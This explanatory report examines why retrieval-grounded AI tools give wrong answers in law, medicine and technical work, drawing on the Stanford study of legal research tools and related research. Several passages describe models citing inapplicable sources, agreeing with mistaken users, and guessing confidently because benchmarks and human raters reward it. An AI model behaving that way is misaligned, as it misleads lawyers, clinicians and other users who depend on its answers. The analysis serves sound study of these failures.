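# Why retrieval grounding fails in law, medicine and technical work

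## How retrieval grounding works and what counts as a failure

Retrieval grounding makes a language model answer from documents instead of from memory. A program searches a collection, such as case law, clinical guidelines or software manuals, and gives the model the text it finds. The model then writes an answer that cites that text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Lewis and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020, and companies now use it widely to adapt general models to specialist work.

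A model's prior knowledge, which it learned in training and can state unaided, stops at its training date and is thin on obscure matters. A model without documents may give a realistic but wrong year when asked when a court decided an obscure case. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system looks the case up. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study of legal research tools, compares this to the difference between a closed-book and an open-book exam. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) explains that retrieval is useful in medicine because guidelines and drug information change often and clinicians need evidence they can check. Retrieval is meant to provide both current information and checkable evidence, since new documents can be added to the collection without retraining the model.

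### One question, step by step

*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) uses this question as an illustration: what was the standard rate of French corporate income tax for fiscal years opening on or after 1 January 2018? The answer is 33⅓%, and the authority is Article 219 of the French tax code as it stood then.

Before a user asks a question, software cuts the tax code and every other document in the collection into passages. A passage may be a paragraph, an article or a fixed number of words. Short passages keep the model's prompt compact, but a cut can separate a rule from the list of things it covers. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives an example from Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution. One sub-item contains only a list of religious entities, temples and their charitable organisations. The rule that governments may not tax these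 bodies is in the article's opening clause and the item above the list. If a search returns only the sub-item, the model receives the list without the rule.

A second program, the encoder, turns each passage into an embedding: a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, placed so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. When the tax question arrives, the same encoder turns it into an embedding too, and the system measures how close the question lies to each passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question with embedding $q$ and a passage with embedding $p$,

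$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator divides out their lengths as vectors, so only their direction affects the score. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose, using invented vectors with only three entries each, that the question is (2, 1, 0), the 2018 version of Article 219 is (4, 2, 1), today's version is (4, 2, 1.1) and an article on inheritance is (0, 1, 3). The scores are 0.976, 0.971 and 0.141. The inheritance article scores far below both versions of the company tax article, but those two versions differ by only 0.005, so a small change in the wording of the question could reverse their order.

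The system pastes the *k* highest-scoring passages into the prompt beside the question. Kim and colleagues set *k* at 16, partly to keep the checking manageable for their medical annotators. The prompt often includes an instruction to answer only from the supplied text, and the model then writes its answer and attaches citations. But the instruction does not remove the model's prior knowledge, and a reader cannot tell from a finished sentence whether it came from a passage or from training. A citation doesn't prove that the sentence came from a passage either. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's research tool may add citations in a second pass, after the model has written the statement.

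Many working systems add stages around this core. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) describes three. A router decides whether the question needs a search at all. A rewriter rephrases the question to resemble the documents, sometimes by drafting a hypothetical answer and searching for similar text. A reranker reorders the candidate passages before they reach the model that writes the answer. The stages run in a fixed order, and the relevant passage can be lost at any of them.

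### Agentic search

In the newer form, the model directs the search. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) describes a loop in which the model reasons over the question and everything found so far, then either issues another query or stops and answers. On the tax question, an agent might retrieve the current rate, find that the passage gives no figure for 2018, then search for the finance law that changed the rate and open it. Some agents also check their drafts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists among the standard components a step in which the agent searches again if it detects an unsupported claim in its own output. The models that Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested for *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of factuality benchmarks from Google, averaged three to five web searches per question.

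An agent can retrieve information without embeddings. Programming assistants such as Claude Code explore a code repository with commands that list files and match exact strings, and then read the files themselves. Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026) describe three advantages of this approach in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*: functions aren't separated from the code around them, the agent always works on the live version, and it can follow an exact name where an embedding search would return a dozen functions with similar wording. However, long file listings fill up the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can take in at once, and accuracy falls as irrelevant material accumulates. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) applies the same approach to ordinary document collections, without an index.

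In agentic search, the model generates the queries and can search repeatedly, but the documents stay the same. If a collection holds only today's tax code, a tenth search for an earlier year's rate will still return today's rate.

### What sets professional sources apart

Magesh and colleagues point out that a legal collection can include documents that are false, lack authority or don't apply to the question. Designers of general RAG tests often assume that every document in the collection is true, authoritative and applicable. The answer to a professional question depends on an authority, meaning a source that settles the question, such as a statute, a binding judgment, a clinical guideline or a technical standard. Each authority has a rank, a date, a scope and a history, and its text alone often shows none of them.

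Ranking of sources is most familiar in law, where a constitution outranks a statute and a higher court binds a lower one. Medicine also ranks its sources, but more loosely. Kim and colleagues searched a collection of clinical guidelines, research papers, textbooks and Wikipedia, and cosine similarity gives no type of source precedence over the others.

Dates cause trouble because a provision can keep its name while its content changes. Article 219 set the standard rate at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. Successive versions of an article often differ by a single figure, so their embeddings are nearly identical, and a plain similarity search ignores the separate data fields that hold each version's start and end dates. Reconstructing an old version can also take work. De Martim notes that an amending law typically gives only the new wording, so somebody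 has to apply the amendments in sequence to recover the text in force on a given day.

Scope covers place, patient group, product version and whatever else limits where a source applies. Feng (2026), in *GT-FENG*, reports a case from Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. When asked for Oklahoma's income limit for parents in July 2025, the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 41%. That was wrong for Oklahoma, but it was the current limit in Iowa and had been Oklahoma's limit in 2018. Feng therefore judges whether an answer is correct relative to the quantity asked about, the jurisdiction, the date and the legal definition in use. Whether a paediatric dose or a software command is correct similarly depends on the age group or the version number, and an excerpt can easily omit the heading that gives it.

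A source's history is what later institutions have done to it. The presumption of innocence clause in Brazil's constitution has kept the same wording since 1988. In 1991 Brazil's Supreme Court held that the clause did not prevent imprisonment after a second court had upheld a conviction. The court reversed itself in 2009, returned to its 1991 position in 2016, and reversed itself again in 2019. Someone who retrieved only the clause would not learn of these rulings. Similarly, the text of a common-law judgment does not change when a later court overrules it. Lawyers therefore consult a citator, such as KeyCite or Shepard's, which records how later cases and laws have treated a source.

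### When an answer counts as grounded

LexisNexis advertised its research tool, Lexis+ AI, as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A hallucination, loosely, is false or made-up output from a model, but the company's claim holds only if the word means only citations to documents that do not exist. Magesh and colleagues show that a citation to a real document can still be wrong. They asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named and linked to *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided in the Eastern District of Virginia in 2010. Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, which was hardly notable, since it was unpublished and only one later decision outside the same litigation had cited it. The likely cause of the error is the similarity search described above. The plaintiff's name was William Luther, and the word "judge" appears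 nine times in an order of some 900 words, which was apparently enough for the search to rate the document as similar to the question.

Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it follows from the text supplied to the model, so a working link is not enough. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) instructs its automated judge to count a sentence as supported when the supplied context entails it, and Cheng and colleagues fail a whole response if a single informative claim lacks such support. The Wilgarten answer fails this test because nothing in the order indicates that Wilgarten wrote it.

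A wrong answer to the tax question can pass this test. If a model is given today's Article 219 and answers 25% with a citation, the whole answer follows from the supplied text but is wrong for 2018. Magesh and colleagues therefore also require that the source govern the question. They first score an answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and then score the correct answers for groundedness. The table applies their labels to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

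| Label | Meaning | Example | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and grounded | True, with valid references to relevant authority | Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Correct but misgrounded | True, but the cited source does not support the claim or does not apply | Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case on police questioning | Hallucination |
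| Correct but ungrounded | True, with no citation for the key claims | Yes, with no case named | Incomplete |
| Incorrect | Contains a false statement | No such right exists | Hallucination |
| Refusal | No answer, or an irrelevant one | The tool declines | Incomplete |

The narrower definition is defensible because it separates the model's errors from the search engine's, so a developer knows which of the two to repair, and because a program can apply it by comparing two texts. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that irrelevant search results and stale data reflect different capabilities from hallucination and should be tested separately. They divide citation errors more finely than the Stanford scheme does. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist or the model has misidentified it. In a content failure, the source exists but does not support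 the claim. For example, one model claimed that a question set called SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited a real paper on it, but that paper requires answers that do not change over time. However, neither category covers a model that accurately reports a withdrawn guideline.

The wider definition is the right one for lawyers and doctors, because they receive the output of the whole system. Magesh and colleagues observe that, under the vendor's definition, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations. The wider definition takes more work to apply. An answer is often wrong because of some other document, such as a later case that displaced the one cited, so no program can judge the answer by reading the cited text alone, and people with legal training have to score the answers by hand. Some classifications are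 also debatable. An overruled case may still give a researcher a useful start, though Magesh and colleagues scored such citations as misgrounded.

### Four failures

Kim and colleagues sort the faults of these systems by the stage where they occur, whether in retrieving evidence, selecting from it or writing the response. Magesh and colleagues sort them by cause. They list poor retrieval, inapplicable authority, reasoning errors and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with a mistaken user, and warn that several causes often combine in one bad answer. Four failures matter most across law, medicine and technical work, and the French tax question could produce any of them.

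1. The system misses the right source. The 2018 version of Article 219 is absent from the collection, or it is present and other passages outrank it.
2. The source does not apply. The system finds today's Article 219, quotes it accurately and answers 25%.
3. The model misreads the source. It has the 2018 text in front of it and reports a reduced rate for small companies as the standard one.
4. The model or the user trusts the source too much. A retrieved web page gives a wrong rate and the model repeats it, although it would have given the right one unaided, or an accountant sees a link to the tax code and files the return without opening it.

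## Three explanations of why it fails

When a grounded tool gives an accountant 25% instead of 33⅓%, the model may be too weak, the search method may not distinguish one year's law from another's, or the model may have answered when its sources didn't settle the question. Each explanation has defenders among researchers and engineers, and each calls for a different remedy. If the models are too weak, users only need to wait for better ones. If the search method is at fault, somebody has to rebuild the document collections. If models have learned to guess, developers have to change how they train and score them.

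### The failures are temporary

Vendors of legal research tools promised early on that grounding would solve the problem. LexisNexis (2023) put Lexis+ AI on general sale in the United States on 25 October 2023, promising "hallucination-free" citations, and said in its press release that the tool checked every citation against Shepard's, the company's citator. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, followed in November with AI-Assisted Research. The ABA Journal reported that Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, told a press briefing that the tool's makers had worked to "dramatically reduce hallucinations". In *Legal Industry Reaction to AI-Assisted Research on Westlaw Precision*, a round-up on the Thomson Reuters blog Legal Current, a journalist recounts Dahn describing hallucinations as a pretty low bar to clear for people who know what they are doing. In February 2024 a Thomson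 Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues, who quote the remark, observe that no vendor had backed such claims with evidence.

The reasoning was that a model invents cases because it works from memory, so a model that works from a closed collection of real cases should not invent any. Thomson Reuters also pointed to the quality of its collection. In the company's *Legal research meets generative AI*, product director Erik Lindberg credits nearly 150 years of work by attorney-editors, whose summaries, topic numbers and KeyCite records the model relies on heavily.

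This argument is good for invented cases but weaker for everything else, as the vendors partly conceded. In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, LexisNexis vice president Wellen writes that "our promise is not perfection". The guarantee covers the links, and she accepts that no generative tool is fully accurate. Thomson Reuters responded on Legal Current that the Stanford study's results differed dramatically from the company's own testing. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, later proposed replacing the word "hallucinations" with "errors", because people often use "hallucinations" to mean only fabrication.

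Checking citations against Shepard's doesn't prevent these errors either. In one answer from the Stanford study, Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an abortion case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that describes *Casey* and that no court had overturned, so a citator check on *Reynolds* alone would have found nothing wrong.

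The stronger version of the argument, from 2025 and 2026, relies more on agentic search than on trusted content. A model that can search again, open whole documents and check its own citations should avoid many of the mistakes that come from a single search. In FastForward's *Thomson Reuters unveils AI agent for legal research*, Omar Bari, Thomson Reuters' vice president of applied research, says the company designed CoCounsel Legal to navigate Westlaw like an experienced researcher. David Wong, its chief product officer, still urges customers to check the results.

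Software engineers have gone furthest with this approach. jxnl.co's *Why I Stopped Using RAG for Coding Agents and You Should Too* (2025) describes how an engineer at Cline, which makes a coding assistant, turned against retrieval after building a popular retrieval project. He now calls himself "actively anti-RAG", arguing that code has a logical structure an agent can explore directly. The team behind Claude Code came to a similar conclusion. At AI Engineer Europe 2026, Kuba Rogut of the search-database company turbopuffer cited the account of Boris Cherny, who leads that team. Early versions of Claude Code searched a local database of embeddings, but searching the files themselves repeatedly proved simpler and worked better. *Claude Code Doesn't Index Your Codebase. Here's What It Does Instead*, on Vadim's blog, quotes a Claude engineer who said that agentic search won "by a lot". These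 are developers' accounts of their own products, without published figures. The rival assistant Cursor chose to index its users' code for similarity search.

daily.dev's *The RAG Obituary*, a summary of an essay by Nicolas Bustamante, extends the argument to professional documents. Context windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens, or word fragments, to more than two million. Bustamante, who has built financial research platforms, argues that an agent can now read complete documents and follow their cross-references, so the machinery of passages, embeddings and rerankers is becoming obsolete.

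Reading more doesn't by itself reveal that a source is out of date. AkitaOnRails' *Is RAG Dead?* (2026) describes a safeguard revealed by a leak of Claude Code's internals. The program treats its stored notes as hints that the model must verify before relying on them, because a note may be stale or contradicted by something later. A legal agent that checked every retrieved statute this way might look for an amendment that a similarity search had missed.

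Some test results support the optimists, but they come from questions with single, stable answers. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA's short factual questions. About 3% of the set is faulty, so there is little left to gain. Code is also a favourable case, because a repository normally presents one working version of each file and a programmer can run the program to check an answer. A law library keeps overruled judgments beside good ones, and a lawyer who cites the wrong one gets no error message. The coding companies' experience therefore carries over to law only where a persistent reader could find something in the collection, such as a repealing act or a later judgment, that reveals the mistake.

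Some practitioners accept the criticism of crude similarity search but still expect to need retrieval. In *Stop Saying RAG Is Dead*, Husain and Clavié (2025) agree that compressing a whole document into one embedding loses critical information. They add that models learn nothing after training ends, and that pasting everything into every query is not economical even with a million-token window. In TWIML AI's *Is RAG Dead?* (2026), Alex Bowcut, head of engineering at the tax-compliance company Sphere, says that whether RAG is dead depends on the application. In his application, every conclusion needs the correct legal citation and has to withstand expert review.

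### Similarity search does not fit professional knowledge

De Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, makes the most developed case that the fault lies in the search. He argues that grounding has changed the kind of legal errors systems make but has not eliminated them. Ungrounded systems invented citations outright, while grounded ones tend to cite real documents that are out of date, taken out of context or missing the act that gives them authority.

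A similarity search finds the passage that most resembles the question, but a lawyer needs the rule that was in force on a certain date and the official act that put it in force. De Martim takes his account of legal validity from three theorists. Hans Kelsen held that each legal rule derives its validity from a higher one. H. L. A. Hart separated ordinary rules from the rules by which a legal system creates, changes and recognises them. Niklas Luhmann described law as a system that changes only through operations it recognises, such as a statute, a constitutional amendment or a binding judgment. On this account, a rule remains law until a recognised act ends it, even if nobody mentions it any more. Thousands of documents may still quote a rule that ended years ago, so neither the number of mentions nor the distance between two embeddings can show whether a rule is in force.

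De Martim expresses this as a chain of events. Each event $e_i$ turns one state of a provision, $s_{i-1}$, into the next, $s_i$, and the full history behind the state $s_n$ can be drawn as

$$\xrightarrow{\;e_0\;}\,s_0\,\xrightarrow{\;e_1\;}\,s_1\,\xrightarrow{\;e_2\;}\,\cdots\,\xrightarrow{\;e_n\;}\,s_n$$

where $e_0$ is the original enactment. Article 6 of Brazil's constitution, which lists social rights, dates from 1988. Amendments added housing in 2000, food in 2010, transport in 2015 and a basic-income provision in 2021. To say whether the constitution contained a right to housing in 1999, a system has to find the last event before that date and return the text it left in force. That text is the 1988 list, so the answer is no.

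Ordinary retrieval has three defects by this standard. The system loses the structure of the document (which De Martim calls "mereological blindness"), its place in time ("diachronic blindness"), or the record of which act gave the rule its force ("causal opacity").

A search loses the structure of a text when it returns a sub-item without the clause that governs it, as with the list of religious bodies in Article 150. Splitting the text more carefully helps, but a system may record that a sub-item belongs to Article 150 and still pass it to the model without the clause. De Martim traces the problem to cosine similarity, which is symmetrical, so passage A is as close to passage B as B is to A. Legal dependence runs one way, because the sub-item needs the opening clause to mean anything, while the clause does not need that particular sub-item. A ranked search also can't guarantee a complete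 list. If an article has eleven items and the system returns the ten best passages, it leaves out one item without warning.

A collection loses information about time when it treats a legal text as fixed. It may hold only the current wording, or the original act and its amendments without the combined text that results. If it holds a full copy of every version, a search returns many near-duplicates, as it would for Article 219. Even a perfect set of dated texts would not show that a court had reinterpreted a clause.

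A search engine returns passages with scores, but the scores don't show the record of authority, such as which amendments or rulings apply. That information may be in data fields the user never sees. In the Brazilian rulings on the presumption of innocence, for example, the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that courts could imprison people immediately after a jury convicts them. It relied on a different clause of the constitution and left its 2019 ruling standing as the general rule. A lawyer who sees only the most similar judgment cannot tell whether it states the general rule, an abandoned one or an exception.

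De Martim argues that scaling cannot repair these defects. A larger or legally trained model writes better and performs better on legal tasks, but the missing guarantees concern the collection and the search. Better embeddings estimate relevance more accurately, but relevance is the wrong target. Agents come closer because they can fetch a version of a law and compare it with the next. But an agent that writes its own database queries can omit the filter that excludes repealed versions, and the query will still run. Even with perfect tools, an agent can fetch the right text without checking whether a court has reinterpreted it. He therefore wants the legally critical work done by fixed functions, such as one that returns the version valid on a given date. The model would only translate the user's question into calls to those functions and turn the results into prose.

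Part of this argument is nearly indisputable, because no model can find a repeal in a collection that doesn't record it. The rest needs evidence. If a collection holds the original act and every amendment, a capable model could in principle apply the amendments in order, as a human lawyer does. De Martim rejects this approach because the reconstruction would be probabilistic. He requires a reproducible guarantee, which a model that got the text right 999 times in 1,000 would not meet. Many users would accept that rate, but De Martim tests no existing systems, so the paper doesn't show whether current models come near it.

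He acknowledges that his remedy requires legal experts to map each document, track every amendment and adapt the scheme to each jurisdiction, and that an error in the database will reach the output with an audit trail that shows no problem. He accepts similarity search for exploratory research and informal advice. His scheme mainly covers statutes and constitutions. Magesh and colleagues note that in case law, text from the right place and time may still not apply because a special condition is unmet, and that there may be no set of documents that settles a novel question. Medicine and engineering have fewer formal procedures than law, though a guideline committee or standards body can withdraw a document much as a legislature repeals an act.

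### Models mishandle the text they receive

Even after a perfect search, the model can make mistakes when it writes the answer. Magesh and colleagues suggest that when a special rule conflicts with a general one, the model may follow its prior knowledge over the retrieved passage, because it may have seen far more text supporting the general rule in training. They also cite experiments on general question answering that found the opposite weakness, where irrelevant passages that look relevant make the answers worse. Fan and colleagues found that models often cite a suitable source and then add details it doesn't contain, even with web search.

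*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) focuses on why models answer when they should decline. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

They trace the problem first to pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Nothing about a name predicts a birthday, so a model that has rarely or never seen the date cannot tell it from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting errors:

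$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it would misclassify in an even mixture of valid and false ones. The term $|V|/|E|$ is the ratio of possible valid statements to possible false ones, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays the last two terms are small, so $\mathrm{err}$ is at least about twice $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts errors on at least a fifth of birthday questions. A retrieval system relies on the same kind of memory when its search finds nothing useful, and obscure cases and rare drug interactions probably resemble birthdays in this respect.

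Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Suppose a search returns nothing on the French tax rate for 2018, and the answer the model remembers has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while saying that the sources don't cover 2018 earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues note that their result also applies to models with retrieval, because this grading still rewards guessing whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

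Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then gains by answering only if

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{that is, if } p>t.$$

With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. The 30% guess about French tax scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points on average, so abstaining is now the better choice.

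Human preferences can encourage fabrication, as the benchmarks do. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that developers often train models against a reward model, a program that imitates human ratings. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance. Using a larger model may not help much. Fan and colleagues review work by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that larger models generally hallucinate less when a task calls for an answer, but not necessarily when it calls for a refusal.

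Guessing is not necessarily permanent. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can evaluate their own answers. If a model already has a usable signal of doubt, different scoring could train it to act on it. Better models also avoid some misreadings. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the word was in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found one.

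The scoring argument also leaves out much of what goes wrong in professional work. Kalai and colleagues exclude errors that nobody could detect from the prompt and response alone, as when a user means landlines and the model answers about mobile phones. A superseded source can cause this kind of error. Today's Article 219, supplied without a date, looks like a complete answer to the tax question. A model that is well calibrated in general could still be confident of 25%, and penalizing guesses would not prevent the error. Bad incentives therefore explain wrong answers much better when the sources are visibly thin than when they look sufficient.

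### What each explanation predicts

A single wrong answer can have all of these causes, so the explanations are easiest to separate by changing one thing at a time. One test is to replace the model and keep the documents. Another is to keep the model and add status data, such as when a source took effect, where it applies and what has replaced it. The search has to use this data for the change to have any effect. The predictions below are inferences from the arguments above.

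| Explanation | The model improves and the documents stay the same | The documents gain status data and the model stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The failures are temporary | All four failures shrink, including the use of superseded sources, as long as the collection holds some trace of the change | Modest gains, because a weak model still searches badly and misreads what it finds |
| Similarity search does not fit professional knowledge | Misreading shrinks, but superseded and inapplicable sources keep turning up | Errors about which source applies fall sharply, while misreading continues |
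| Models mishandle the text they receive | Some misreading disappears, but guessing continues unless developers also reward abstention | Better passages reach the model, which still sometimes overrides them, adds to them or answers when they are insufficient |

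## How often grounded legal research tools are wrong

The best-known tally of legal AI errors is a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. By November 2026 it held more than 2,000 decisions, most of them involving people who represented themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The database can't be used to calculate an error rate because it leaves out AI-assisted filings that were sound. It also provides little evidence about grounded tools. When it was a fifth of its present size, most of the incidents came from consumer chatbots and few from legal research platforms, according to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026). Measuring an error rate requires a fixed set of questions and someone qualified to grade the answers.

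### The Stanford test of 2024 products

Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before testing the tools, so that they couldn't later pick the questions that made the tools look bad. They took twenty word for word from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, and twenty from a bar exam course, and wrote or adapted the other 162.

| Group | Questions | Example |
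|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Did a state court decide a prisoner's claim "on the merits" if it explained its refusal without mentioning federal law? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | In the Sixth Circuit, must employers accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels |
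| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in *Candela Laser Corp. v. Cynosure*? |

The researchers put the questions to three commercial tools. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research search cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only practice guides written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, GPT-4 answered the same questions without retrieval. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and allowed access only after the first results were published without that tool. The researchers therefore tested Westlaw in late May, about a month after the others. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) covered the second round.

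Three graders with legal expertise scored the answers by hand. A fourth, working only from the written instructions, regraded a sample of 48 and reached the same verdict on 85.4% of them. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which removes it:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both graders had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The study's kappa was 0.77, which implies a $p_e$ of about 0.37. Grading was consistent enough to make large differences between tools meaningful, but not gaps of two or three points.

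"Hallucinated" here again covers misgrounded answers as well as false ones.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 words |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, more than any of the three grounded tools. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing those two comes closest to isolating the effect of retrieval, and Westlaw's rate was only ten percentage points lower. The comparison is still rough, because Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

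Ask Practical Law AI has a low hallucination rate mostly because many of its answers are incomplete. Close to half of its complete answers are hallucinated, about the same share as for Westlaw and twice the share for Lexis+ AI. Among direct responses, neither Ask Practical Law AI nor Westlaw, both Thomson Reuters products, was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

Length explains part of Westlaw's poor showing, since one false statement is enough to spoil an answer and a longer answer makes more statements. Suppose that errors fall evenly across the text, at a rate that spoils 17% of answers 219 words long. The same rate would spoil about 26% of answers 350 words long:

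$$1-(1-0.17)^{350/219}\approx 0.26$$

Westlaw's actual figure was 33%, so by this rough estimate, length accounts for about half of the gap between the two products. That doesn't help a lawyer who has to check every sentence, because longer answers also take longer to verify.

Hallucination rates were slightly higher on questions specific to a place or time, but they were also high on ordinary bar exam questions. The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, partly because graders counted a refusal as correct on these questions alone if it mentioned finding no pertinent sources.

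Thomson Reuters objected that its own tests came out very differently, but outsiders can't check this because the legal vendors had published no benchmark results. Different questions may explain part of the gap. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones, reasoning that lawyers need research most where courts disagree or the law is changing. They do not offer their rates as an estimate for everyday use, and only the vendors know what their customers ask. The figures refute the claim that retrieval had solved hallucination, but they don't measure the chance that a particular lawyer's next answer will be wrong. With 202 questions, the sampling error is roughly five points either way for Lexis+ AI and six or seven for Westlaw.

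### Different products, different causes

The three commercial tools list the documents their searches returned. The researchers compared those lists with the answers to infer why each hallucination occurred. The shares below add up to more than 100% because one hallucination can have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
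| The answer relied on an authority that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned wrongly about the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Retrieval problems were the most common contributor to hallucinations in Lexis+ AI, and reasoning errors were the most common in Westlaw, but these are shares of very different totals, about 34 hallucinations for Lexis+ AI and 67 for Westlaw. In counts, a failed search contributed to about 16 bad answers from Lexis+ AI and 13 from Westlaw, and an inapplicable authority contributed to about 13 and 15. The two products' searches therefore failed about equally often. Reasoning errors contributed to about 10 bad answers from Lexis+ AI and 41 from Westlaw, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the products.

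This suggests that no single component is to blame. Most of Westlaw's errors, such as reporting the opposite of what a court had held, would have remained even with a perfect search, while most of Lexis+ AI's would have remained even if the model had made no mistakes reading what the search returned. The evidence is indirect, however, because the researchers could see which documents a search returned but not which passages reached the model. Some apparent reasoning errors may therefore have come from a badly cut excerpt.

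### A trial in a public defender's office

The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, ran a smaller trial under working conditions. Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, describe how experienced defenders submitted 100 queries to NotebookLM, Google's tool for questioning a set of supplied documents. The tool had a small collection of relevant briefs from the office, and still 66% of its answers had problems. The defenders reported three main kinds:

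- invented citations, or wrong references to the source material
- failure to deal with the finer points of a legal situation
- answers that were incomplete, wordy or partly about something else

The 66% measures how often a specialist found an answer unsatisfactory, so it shouldn't be compared with Stanford's hallucination rates of 17% and 33%. It includes answers whose only fault may have been length, and Stammbach and colleagues do not break the total down by type of fault. The trial used a small collection that somebody had already chosen for relevance, so if a tool invented a citation there, the size of the law library was not the cause.

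The office gave up on generated answers. With researchers from Princeton and Stanford, it built a search engine over 2,896 of its appellate briefs, plus internal documents and public directives. The engine returns actual paragraphs, and a language model writes only a short summary of each brief's issue and facts to help defenders decide which to open. In later evaluations, defenders judged 66% of the paragraphs they reviewed relevant. That is coincidentally the same figure as before, but an irrelevant paragraph takes a defender only a few seconds to read, while a false citation can end up in a filing.

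### How lawyers do on the same questions

Human researchers also make mistakes, which the figures so far don't measure. Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, compared lawyers with AI tools in its *VLAIR* legal research report, published in October 2025. Large law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, supplied 200 questions on US law with reference answers. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Lawyers at an American firm answered the same questions within two weeks, using any research tool except generative AI.

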